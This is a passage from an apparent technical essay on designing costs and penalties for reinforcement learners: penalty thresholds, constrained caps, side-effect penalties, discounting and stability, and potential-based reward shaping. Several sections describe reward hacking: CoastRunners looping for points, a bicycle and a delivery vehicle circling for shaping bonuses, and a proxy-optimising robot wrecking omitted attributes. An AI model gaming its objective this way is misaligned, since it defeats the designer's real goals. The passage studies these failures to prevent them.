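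Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite one-off penalty p for failing is enough to keep the optimal policy in the kernel. From any state in the kernel, at least one policy never fails, so raising p doesn't change its total cost. From a state outside the kernel, every policy fails within some number of steps T. The discounted penalty is then at least γᵀp, so the total cost rises without limit as p rises. At some finite p, leaving the kernel therefore has a higher total cost than staying, whichever state in the kernel the policy starts from. Raising p further doesn't change the optimal policy, because the policies that could still be optimal never incur the penalty.

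Translated from rewards into costs, the paper's threshold for systems that move in discrete steps is

p* = [ V_in − c_out (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (c_stay − c_leave)/γ ] / γᵀ

V_in is the total cost of the best safe policy from the worst starting state in the kernel. The lowest stage cost outside the kernel is c_out. The highest stage cost of an action that keeps the system inside is c_stay, and the lowest stage cost of one that doesn't is c_leave. The bracket is thus a generous estimate of what the learner could save by leaving. (When stage costs outside the kernel are positive, a quick failure cuts them short, and the bound then needs c_out = 0 to be reliable.)

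The theorem assumes bounded stage costs and deterministic dynamics, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that every doomed state leads to failure within the same time T. In continuous time, this last assumption excludes many ordinary smooth models, in which a doomed system can take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models predict the time of failure poorly anyway.

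A short-sighted learner is hard to deter with a delayed penalty. A penalty p that lies T steps ahead has a weight of only γᵀp in the present decision, so p must grow exponentially with T to keep the same effect. In the paper's example, a robot drives at a speed of 0.2 along a shelf of length 1 and incurs a cost of 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it goes over the near edge instead, it falls for a time T, receives a reward of 1 per unit of time on the way down, and then breaks. With continuous discounting at a time constant of 1, the exact penalty for breaking above which driving is better than falling is 4.4 for a fall that lasts 1 unit of time, 39 for a fall of 3 and 295 for a fall of 5.

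Making the learner more far-sighted helps only up to a point. For a fall of 1 unit, the threshold is 59 at a time constant of 0.2, 4.4 at 1 and 5.4 at 10, because a more far-sighted robot also counts more of the cost of crossing the shelf. Applying the penalty earlier works better. If the designer applies it when the robot goes over the edge instead of when it hits the ground, a penalty of 2 is enough even for the fall of 5 units. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers who can identify two doomed states, one leading to the other, to penalise the earlier one.

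The threshold also depends on the rest of the cost function. The paper computes it for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, at γ = 0.6. With a reward of 1 for sitting exactly at the target and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough. If the designer instead rewards every state near the target height, whatever the satellite's speed, the required penalty is 111, because the satellite can collect rewards in states where it can no longer avoid failure. A third version ignores the satellite's position and assigns costs only to thrust and high speed. It requires a penalty of 136, because some safe states cost more than states where failure is unavoidable. Changing the task reward may therefore make a previously adequate penalty too small.

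### A bound the designer can compute

Few engineers could fill in all the terms of p*. Thomas and colleagues have a simpler bound, which requires only the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the number of steps H within which a doomed system must fail. In their version the penalty recurs. After a violation the learner receives −C at every step for ever. The bound, in rewards, is

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

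The proof compares the highest possible return after an unsafe action with the return the learner can guarantee after a safe one. After an unsafe action, the learner receives at most r_max per step for H steps and −C per step after that, for a discounted total of at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ). After a safe action, it can stay safe forever and receive at least r_min per step, for a discounted total of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the first total to be lower than the second and rearranging gives the bound.

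For rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 10:

| Discount factor γ | Recurring penalty C must exceed | Equivalent one-off penalty at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,023 | 2,046 |

A recurring penalty of 0.11 looks negligible next to a reward of 1, but it never stops.

Thomas and colleagues used this formula in an algorithm for four simulated robots, with H = 10 and γ = 0.99, and recomputed C from the rewards seen so far. The algorithm had far fewer violations than several earlier methods for safe reinforcement learning, at comparable returns. These results don't quite test the theory, because the guarantee for a learned model requires the learner to assume the worst next state that its models allow. The researchers found that averaging over the models worked better, probably because assuming the worst case made the learner explore too little.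 *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) later adapted the argument to learners that train only on recorded data.

Both thresholds also assume that the learner always takes the lowest-cost action. Soft actor-critic, one of the most widely used algorithms, instead keeps the learner exploring by adding a bonus for randomness to the objective. The bonus is the policy's entropy multiplied by a "temperature" α. The optimal policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(−Q/α). This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty rules out an unsafe action completely.

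*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker form of the guarantee, that for any δ above zero, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each action that leaves the kernel at or below δ. Above some finite penalty, the most probable action in each state is safe, so always choosing that action after training gives a safe policy. If the policy stays random, δ applies to each decision, so the risk accumulates. For example, if every state offers one action that leaves the kernel and the policy takes it 0.1% of the time, the chance of leaving within 1,000 decisions is 63%.

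The penalty has to grow with the temperature α. With two actions, keeping the probability of the unsafe one at 0.1% requires its Q to be 6.9α higher than the other's, so doubling the temperature doubles the required gap. But the randomness also pushes the learner away from states where many actions are dangerous. In experiments with a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood more disturbance. The hopping robots had a penalty of 500 for falling, and some of them learned to stand still.

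### When a larger penalty does harm

Massiani and colleagues proved in 2021 that penalties above the threshold never make the policy worse. The parked vehicle's behavior is largely consistent with this theorem, even though its regret is 79.8 at a penalty of 1,000,000. Staying in the depot is the only policy with no risk of collision, so it is also the lowest-cost policy that meets that condition. The theorem defines optimality under the rule "never fail", whereas the designer was willing to accept one collision in 10,000 trips.

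When a robot can do its job without any risk, the two standards agree and a higher penalty does no harm. They differ when every useful action carries some risk. Even the safest driving cannot rule out a collision, so strictly speaking the kernel contains no driving states. In their closing discussion, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm optimality when random disturbances leave no state from which safety can be guaranteed. They suggest a limit on risk instead.

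Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, keep the penalty and change the definition of safety. They call a policy safe if it makes failure as improbable as possible. Their penalty is whichever is larger, the highest ordinary stage cost or

(highest stage cost − lowest stage cost) × D / C

Here D is the longest expected time to the end of the episode, over all states and all policies that finish. C measures how much the learner controls whether the episode ends safely. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, across all states, between their chances of ending safely. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

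In the delivery trip, suppose that parking consists of 100 steps of waiting at a cost of 1 each, and that stage costs run from 0 to 1. Then D is about 100, C is 0.0001 (the difference between the long route and the depot), and the penalty is about 1,000,000. The vehicle stays parked, which meets the definition of safe but is useless to the designer. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty would be unsafe for all rewards, which can't be right in general because this vehicle already parks at 800,001. The figure is more useful as a sufficient penalty, though they acknowledge that it produces very risk-averse policies. It also treats all failures as equally bad, whether a broken vase or an injured child.

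Very large penalties can disrupt learning even when they don't change the optimal policy. At K = 500,000, the long route is still the best choice, with an expected specified cost of 70. But about one learner in ten has one collision in its first 1,000 trips on that route, which raises its average cost for the route to 520. Staying parked costs only 100, so the learner stops driving and collects no further evidence that could lower the average. At K = 2,000, the same collision would have raised the average only to 22, which would not have changed the learner's choice.

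In their first paper, Massiani and colleagues warn that with neural networks, large penalties can cause poor exploration and ill-conditioned numerical problems, and they recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for lava in a small grid world where a quarter of the learner's moves were replaced by random ones. Small penalties gave unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The best setting depends on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) tested penalty factors for learners with a safeguard that overrides unsafe actions. On a simulated quadrotor, only the higher factors gave stable learning and fewer interventions by the safeguard. In a navigation task with an obstacle always between start and goal, a low factor worked best.

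The vehicle in the depot is an example of what *RLVP* (2026) calls the "inaction trap", in which a dominant penalty leads the policy to a solution that incurs no penalties and achieves nothing. The paper recommends letting the reward for the outcome drive the learning and pairing each penalty with a credit for the behaviour the designer wants instead. It also warns against penalising unproductive steps, since the easiest way to avoid them is to take no steps.

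### Capping harm instead of pricing it

A designer who cannot name a price for a collision may still be able to say how many she would tolerate. A constrained Markov decision process lets her do so. It keeps harm out of the ordinary stage cost c and records it in a separate function h. The learner then has to

minimise E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ h(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where d is the cap. On the delivery trip, c would cover the steps and the undelivered parcel, while h would be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With no discounting, the expected harm is just the probability of a collision.

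With the collision rate capped at 0.01%, the learner takes the long route on every trip, and nobody has to choose a collision penalty. At a cap of 0.5%, the long route is well within the limit, so the learner takes the short route on about 49% of trips, chosen at random. This raises the collision rate to exactly 0.5%, with a regret of 4.85 per trip. At a cap of 0.005%, the learner leaves the vehicle parked half the time, with a regret of 39.9.

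So if the learner may randomise, only one cap gives the truly best policy, whereas any penalty between 1,010 and 800,000 does. But a slightly wrong cap makes the policy only slightly worse, while a penalty that crosses one of the thresholds changes the vehicle's behaviour completely. A regulator or an insurer can also check whether the vehicle stays within a cap.

Most algorithms for these problems turn the cap on harm back into a penalty. They minimise c + λh and adjust the multiplier λ according to how much harm the policy does. Under mild conditions, some λ exists for which at least one solution of the penalised problem also solves the capped one, a property known as strong duality. Massiani and colleagues show in *Safe Value Functions* why this result is less reassuring than it sounds.

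In one example, a learner starts in a safe state with two actions. The safe action keeps it there and earns nothing. The risky action leads to failure but earns a reward of 1 one step later, followed by a penalty p one step after that. The discount factor is 0.1. If the learner takes the risky action with probability θ, its discounted reward and discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The designer caps the risk at 0.01, so the best permitted policy has θ = 0.1.

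With a penalty in place of the cap, the learner maximises

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

For p below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, and for p above 10 it is θ = 0. The correct penalty is therefore p* = 10, but at that value the expression is zero for every θ. The learner then has no reason to choose the policy the designer wants over one that never takes the risk or one that always takes it, at ten times the permitted level. The same tie occurs in the delivery trip, where a cap of 0.5% corresponds to a penalty of about 1,010, at which both routes have the same cost.

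This difficulty disappears when the cap is zero and the assumptions of the viability theorem hold. The learner then faces an ordinary decision problem restricted to actions that stay inside the kernel, and such a problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. Any penalty above the threshold makes unsafe actions strictly worse, so there is no tie to break.

In practice the multiplier tends to swing between too small and too large. Suppose the learner on the delivery trip starts with λ = 0 and a 0.5% cap on harm. It takes the short route and exceeds the cap, so the algorithm raises λ. Once λ passes 1,010, the learner switches to the long route and harm falls far below the cap, so the algorithm lowers λ again. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe the same pattern in larger problems, where a lagging multiplier leaves the policy unsafe while the multiplier is small and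 overcautious once it has grown.

They add a correction that applies only while the policy exceeds the cap. It grows with the size of the violation and shrinks where a small change in the policy would reduce harm sharply, so the learner is less likely to overshoot. Because the correction is zero for any policy within the cap, the original and corrected problems have the same candidate solutions (policies that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum). In simulated navigation and locomotion, the method returned to safety faster than earlier methods and kept more of the reward. It reaches the cap more smoothly, but the designer still has to choose a good cap.

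### Wrong measures and wrong estimates of harm

A cap on expected harm depends on h measuring harm accurately. Suppose the delivery company caps collisions at 0.1% of trips, but the vehicle's sensors register only one collision in twenty. The recorded rate on the short route is then 0.05%, so the learner takes that route on every trip and stays under the cap, even though the real rate is 1%, ten times the limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues remark that specifying such a cost function can be as hard as specifying a reward.

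Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, observe that most researchers use a yes-or-no indicator because they cannot quantify the risk around a dangerous state. The learner gets no signal from an indicator until it has crashed. They replace it with a graded penalty, based on the share of sampled states near a dangerous one in which the policy would choose the action that leads to a collision. On simulated robots, policies trained with this penalty took fewer unsafe actions than those trained with penalties or constraints based on the indicator. The method requires someone to know enough about the task to say which actions are dangerous in which states.

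An indicator penalty, which applies only when a collision occurs, also ignores near misses. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size it could not observe. With a plain collision penalty and a cost for each step, the arm learned to pass within 9.6 mm of the pillars. It succeeded in training, but when Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 mm to 55 mm, it completed fewer than 10% of its tasks without a collision. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The optimal policy already avoided the training pillars, so a larger penalty gave it no reason to stay further away.

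Penalizing the arm for coming within 80 mm of a pillar worked much better. The arm kept a clearance of 47.9 mm and succeeded on more than 88% of tasks at every radius, though its path was about 19% longer. Hao did not test constrained methods but notes that they would also ignore clearance unless the designer included it in the harm function.

Policies also break a correctly specified cap. In one test in *ROSARL*, a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and it still collided often when trained with either of two standard constrained algorithms and a cap of zero. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces many such violations to value-estimation error. A learner trying to reduce harm picks the action with the lowest estimated harm, which is often one whose estimate is too low. If two actions both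 have an expected harm of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the lower of the two estimates averages 9. The update then passes this error back to the estimates for earlier states.

Gao and colleagues compared the harm estimated by two constrained algorithms with the average over 1,000 simulated episodes and found the estimates consistently too low. Their method stores the unsafe states that the learner has visited and adds an extra cost in similar states, which substantially reduced violations at similar performance. The extra cost is a deliberate distortion, like the altered stage costs that compensate for a planner's faulty model, and the method shrinks it when the estimates of harm become too high. If an engineer responded to the same violations by permanently raising the collision penalty, the penalty would be too large once the estimates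 improved.

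## Outcomes the cost leaves out

A cost function that omits an outcome assigns it a cost of zero. Suppose the designer sets the delivery vehicle's collision cost correctly, at 2,000, but forgets about flower beds. On the long route, the vehicle could save two steps by cutting across a park, which would crush a flower bed that the designer values at 30.

| Choice | Specified cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
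| Long route by road | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Long route across the flower bed | 18.2 | 48.2 |

The vehicle cuts across the park, with a regret of 28, and would do so even to save a hundredth of a step. A penalty that is too low still limits how much damage the vehicle will do for a given saving, but a penalty of zero does not. Similar omissions occur in research. One pandemic simulation left out political cost, and some published driving rewards lack whole attributes.

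### A state that grows free of charge

An omission does the most damage when the forgotten quantity grows by itself. Suppose the vehicle is reversing with a trailer. Let x be the angle between them in degrees and u the steering correction, with the crude model

x′ = 2x + u

Without steering, the angle doubles at every step, so 1° becomes 64° after six steps. The stage cost is q·x² + u², where q is the price of the angle relative to steering effort. This is a linear-quadratic regulator with a single state. The optimal total cost from angle x is P·x² for some number P, and the optimal action is u = −Kx. Putting these into the Bellman equation and minimising over u gives

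P = q + 4γP/(1 + γP) and K = 2γP/(1 + γP)

Each step then multiplies the angle by 2 − K, which equals 2/(1 + γP). *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives the matrix version for any number of states.

With q = 1 and no discounting, the first equation becomes P² − 4P − 1 = 0, so P = 4.24 and K = 1.62. The angle is multiplied by 0.38 at each step, so an initial angle of 1° falls below 0.01° in five steps.

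Suppose the designer penalizes steering but omits the angle, so q = 0. Doing nothing then costs 0 at every step, and no policy can cost less, so doing nothing is optimal. A learner that estimates its value as 0 has no value-estimation error, yet the trailer's angle doubles at every step. If the true cost has q = 1, the vehicle has incurred a cost of 5,461 by the time the angle reaches 64°, while the best policy would have incurred 4.24 in total, however long it ran.

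In this example, giving the angle even a very small weight, instead of omitting it, would have prevented the loss of the trailer. At q = 0.000001, a millionth of the correct weight, the undiscounted solution has K = 1.5 and halves the angle at each step, because an angle that kept growing would eventually add more to the cost than any amount of steering. The true cost of that policy is only 2% above the lowest possible.

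A hard limit on the angle can make up for a missing cost term, and the designer then needs to know only which angles are unacceptable. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, analyse this same system with q = 0 and require x to stay between −1 and 1. Doing nothing breaks the limit from any starting point except zero, so the optimal policy steers. It multiplies the angle by 1/(2γ) at each step, which shrinks the angle whenever γ is above 0.5.

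### Detectability

Control theorists rule out the runaway trailer by requiring the system to be detectable through its stage cost, which means that every motion that does not die out by itself affects the cost. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) treats the stage cost as an output of the system, like a sensor reading. If a growing motion always affects that reading, minimising it should also stop the growth.

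Gaitsgory and colleagues state the condition for nonlinear systems. There must be a function W(x), never negative and small near the target, such that at every step

W(x′) − W(x) ≤ −α(|x|) + χ(c(x, u))

Here |x| is the distance from the target, and α and χ are functions that start at zero and increase without limit. Away from the target, W decreases at every step where the system incurs no cost. Since W cannot fall below zero, the system cannot stay away from the target forever without incurring costs.

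With q = 1, the trailer meets the condition even with W = 0, because the stage cost is always at least x². With q = 0 and no steering, the cost is zero while the angle doubles, so W would have to keep falling by larger and larger amounts without becoming negative, which is impossible. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) states that its proof needs the condition too. Without it, a policy can have a finite cost and still be unstable.

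Detectability allows some omissions from the cost. If the vehicle drives forwards and the trailer straightens by itself, say with x′ = 0.5x + u, the designer can leave out the angle and the trailer will still settle. But the condition only concerns stability. A cost that ignores noise can satisfy it even if the vehicle wakes residents at night, because the disturbance dies out by itself.

The condition is not necessary for stability either. The trailer with a hard limit on its angle does not meet it, yet its optimal policy is stable for γ above 0.5. Gaitsgory and colleagues cover such cases with a different condition, strict dissipativity. It requires the cost to be positive everywhere except at the target, after the analyst adds a term that leaves the optimal plan unchanged.

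### Dangers hidden by discounting

Discounting can make a policy unsafe even when the cost includes the danger. In the reversing-trailer example, with the correct weight q = 1 but γ = 0.3, the exact solution is P = 2.84 and K = 0.92. In the model, the angle then grows by 8% per step and exceeds 2,000 times its starting value after 100 steps.

The total cost stays finite because discounting shrinks later costs faster than the growing angle raises them. The first two steps account for 88% of the total. Steering slightly harder, with K = 1.01, would stabilize the system, shrinking the angle by 1% per step. The learner doesn't choose this value because it would raise the discounted cost, though by only 0.7%.

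The usual proof of stability, a cost-to-go that falls at every step, can fail here, because with discounting the Bellman equation gives

V(x′) = (V(x) − c)/γ

Dividing by γ can make the value at the next state higher than the value at the current one. The value falls only if the stage cost c is more than (1 − γ)V(x). Gaitsgory and colleagues use this condition to derive a test for stability. The system is guaranteed to be stable if, for some C below 1/(1 − γ), the optimal total cost from each state is less than C times the lowest stage cost available there. For the trailer, that means P < 1/(1 − γ), which holds when γ is above 0.75. The exact threshold is 1/3, so the test is stricter than necessary. In a two-state example from the same paper, the test requires a γ of about 0.846, but the system stays stable down to about 0.311.

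Few people would choose γ = 0.3, but a slow danger with a low price causes the same trouble at ordinary discount factors. For a state that grows by a factor a when left alone, so that x′ = ax + u, the optimal policy is stable only if

γ > (a − 1)/(q + a(a − 1))

If the state grows by 5% per step without control and its weight in the stage cost is q = 0.001, the discount factor γ has to exceed 0.935 for the optimal policy to stabilize it. At γ = 0.9, the exactly optimal policy lets the state grow by 2.3% per step. At q = 1, almost any discount factor would stabilize it.

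Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, prove a stability result for nonlinear systems that are controllable and detectable through the stage cost. For any region of starting states, however large, and any neighbourhood of the target, however small, the optimal policy brings the system from the region into the neighbourhood and keeps it there if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Stronger assumptions give stronger forms of stability.

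Later papers extend this to random disturbances. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves that a nonlinear system keeps returning to the neighbourhood of its target, again for γ close enough to 1. *Stability Analysis of Stochastic Optimal Control* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2025) covers linear systems and also gives conditions for a fixed γ. In reinforcement learning, *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves local stability for a discounted cost built around a function of the state that some action can always reduce. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) states that, with discounting, an optimal policy no longer guarantees stability from every starting point, and that proving even local stability requires further conditions.

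Raising γ does not always improve stability. De Brusse and colleagues give an example of a two-state system whose optimal controller is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12 and stable again above 0.12. The system would settle without any control, so at γ = 0.1 the optimal controller destabilises a system that was already stable. An older test based on the value function certifies stability in this example only for γ of at least 0.97, and one of the paper's new tests lowers that threshold to 0.30.

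When γ must stay fixed, the paper looks for a stable controller close to the optimal one. In the same example, its better method raises the discounted cost by less than 0.1%, while an alternative raises it by up to 30%. As with the trailer, stability requires a slightly higher cost, and minimising only the discounted cost gives a learner no incentive to accept the increase.

### Attributes that compete for resources

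In the trailer example, the designer could leave only one quantity out of the cost. Most tasks involve many quantities, and improving one often uses resources that another needs. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a robot optimises some of them and ignores the rest.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a human's utility U, which is minus the true cost, rises with each of them. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once the robot has used up the available resources, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps increasing this proxy towards its highest possible value.

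For example, let x measure delivery speed and y the condition of the park, with U = x + y, and let a state be feasible if eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The robot's proxy includes only speed.

| Speed x | Park y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (start) | 0.62 | −1.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 | −1 | −0.51 |
| 0.69 | −5 | −4.31 |
| 0.69 | −20 | −19.3 |

The designer gains at first, because the deliveries were too slow, but past the second row she loses. Speed can never exceed 0.693, but the robot can always get a little closer to that limit by letting the park deteriorate further.

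Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve the proxy. Their main theorem is that for any level of utility, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the human's utility to that level or below. This holds for any optimisation algorithm.

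The theorem requires the feasible states above any given level of utility to form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. The paper proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If speed and the park traded one for one, with x + y ≤ 0 as the constraint, the robot could increase speed indefinitely while utility stayed at zero. Diminishing returns prevent this because each additional unit of speed adds less utility for the resources it uses.

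The lower limits on the attributes matter just as much. If the park could not fall below −1, the robot in the table would stop at a utility of −0.51, which is better than the −1.38 it started from. Optimising an incomplete proxy can therefore be worthwhile if the omitted attributes can't get very bad.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a content recommender. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is their sum. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Whichever two attributes the proxy contains, utility rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level. The example doesn't quite fit the theorem because the limit on the squares keeps utility from falling below −20, so the loss can't be unlimited.

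The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was favourable but recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current systems and how transparent the conditions are. The model leaves out a lot. The robot pursues its proxy forever, and nothing limits its ability to find small gains that cause large losses elsewhere. In its favour, the model does not assume that the robot is hostile or mistaken.

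Adding attributes to the proxy does not solve the problem by itself, because the theorem still applies when only one is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every attribute the proxy omits at its current value. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy then raises true utility by the same amount.

The other is to let the human replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, since the human would have to switch it off immediately to be safe. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as is necessary to improve the proxy. The human should then name the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resource. For small enough changes, improving these also improves her true utility.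 In the example above, she names speed at the start and switches the robot off when x and y both reach zero, because a further trade would gain her nothing.

Combining the two remedies guarantees the best outcome, though neither does so alone. In each round, the human names the attributes with the highest and lowest return, and the robot increases the first at the expense of the second while holding the rest fixed. This process converges to the human's optimum if returns are diminishing, she knows those returns in every round, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up.

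### Penalties for side effects

Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed is hard when nobody can list them. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties on change in general, which would protect the flower bed without naming it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna and co-workers, starts from how easily an agent in state s₁ can get to state s₂:

R(s₁; s₂) = max over π of E[ γᵣᴺ ]

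N is the number of steps policy π takes to reach s₂ from s₁, and γᵣ is a separate discount factor. R is 1 if the agent is already at s₂ and 0 if it can never reach it. At γᵣ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching s₂. A more general version gives partial credit for getting close to s₂, which suits environments where returning to exactly the same state is practically impossible.

Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing:

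penalty = β × average over s of max(0, R(s₀; s) − R(s₁; s))

Here s₁ is the present state, s₀ is the state that inaction would have led to, and β is a weight. The baseline is inaction because using the starting state would give the vehicle a reason to stop a gardener from digging up the bed himself. Attainable utility preservation, a related method, compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other objectives, rather than which states it could reach.

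Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that Krakovna and co-workers compared several penalties of this kind in small grid worlds designed for safety tests. A program can list every state of such a world, which it cannot do for a real street. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory supports using such penalties, but they expect them to remain difficult to implement robustly.

A more basic difficulty is that the penalty is itself a specified cost whose weight somebody has to choose. Suppose a description of the delivery trip records only whether the flower bed is intact and whether the customer has the parcel, which gives four states, all reachable from the depot. Neither damage to the bed nor delivery of the parcel can be undone, so delivering by road leaves two states reachable and delivering across the bed leaves one. With γᵣ = 1 and the penalty applied once, at the end of the trip, it is β/2 for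 the road and 3β/4 for the route across the bed.

| Weight β | Optimal choice under the specified cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Across the flower bed | 28 |
| Between 8 and about 160 | Long route by road | 0 |
| Above about 160 | Stay parked | 79.8 |

The designer no longer has to include flower beds in the stage cost, and a wide range of penalty weights works. But the penalty also counts the delivery as a side effect, so a large weight keeps the vehicle in the depot. The penalty also depends on what the state description includes. If it includes only the parcel, crushing the bed adds no penalty, so the vehicle cuts across the park at any weight low enough to let it deliver at all.

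## Progress bonuses, time costs and the end of an episode

Designers also add terms to a cost function for things they do not value in themselves. The most familiar is a bonus for progress, which is a negative stage cost for each step in the right direction. A learner begins by acting more or less at random, and if the cost changes only at the destination, it has nothing to learn from until it gets there. If the delivery vehicle's route has ten junctions with four exits each, a vehicle driving at random reaches the customer about once in a million trips. With a bonus at every correct turn, the learner can improve from its first trip. This practice, called reward shaping, is common in driving research. DeepMind (2020) describes the same advantage and warns that such bonuses can change the optimal policy.

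### Driving in circles for the bonus

Suppose the customer is ten steps away. The designer gives a bonus of 1 for each step towards the customer and a bonus of 20 for arriving, on the tenth step. Steps in other directions cost nothing. At γ = 0.99, driving straight to the customer collects

(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 20 × 0.99⁹ = 9.56 + 18.27 = 27.8

The vehicle can also drive round a block for ever, two steps towards the customer and two steps back, so that its bonuses run 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. One lap is worth 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, and each lap counts for 0.99⁴ of the one before:

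1.99 / (1 − 0.99⁴) = 50.5

The optimal policy therefore never delivers the parcel. The designer would have to raise the arrival bonus to about 45 to make delivery optimal. A more short-sighted learner would have delivered the parcel, because the direct trip is still better at γ = 0.98 (25.8 against 25.5 for circling) and at γ = 0.9 (14.3 against 5.5). So if a designer tests her bonuses at γ = 0.98 and then raises γ slightly, hoping for better planning, the vehicle will circle the block instead of delivering the parcel.

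Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016) quotes the result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides: the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Circles of the right size are also a very stable way to ride a bicycle, which can't have helped.)

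The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a learner trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the learner found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, the learner scored on average 20% higher than human players. The researchers had taken the bonus for hitting targets from the game's own scoring, which somebody else had designed to keep players entertained on the way to the finish.

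### Paying for a difference in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot have this effect. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the specified stage cost is c − F. A move to a better state earns a bonus, and the move back incurs a charge.

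To see why this is harmless, add up the discounted bonuses over N steps. Step t contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ). The next step contributes −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), among other things, which cancels the positive term. Everything in the middle disappears and leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy starting from s₀ then has the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), so its specified cost is its true cost plus Φ(s₀). Adding the same constant to every policy's cost changes neither their ranking nor their regret, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped cost is equally close to optimal for the original one.

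In the circling example, let Φ be the number of steps of progress towards the customer. The four bonuses of a lap are now 0.99, 0.98, −1.01 and −1, and their discounted sum is exactly zero. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop must sum to zero, which lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give as a simple test.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this scheme with direct shaping, in which the learner receives the potential itself at every step instead of its improvement. Under direct shaping, a vehicle that waits forever one step short of the customer, where Φ = 9, would collect 9 per step, for a discounted total of 900 at γ = 0.99. It would therefore earn more by waiting than by reaching the customer and collecting an arrival bonus of 20.

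Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change without the potential form, other than rescaling the rewards by a positive factor, may produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows something more about the task. Such changes are not always harmful, and the plain bonus of 1 did no harm at γ = 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem by working out the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

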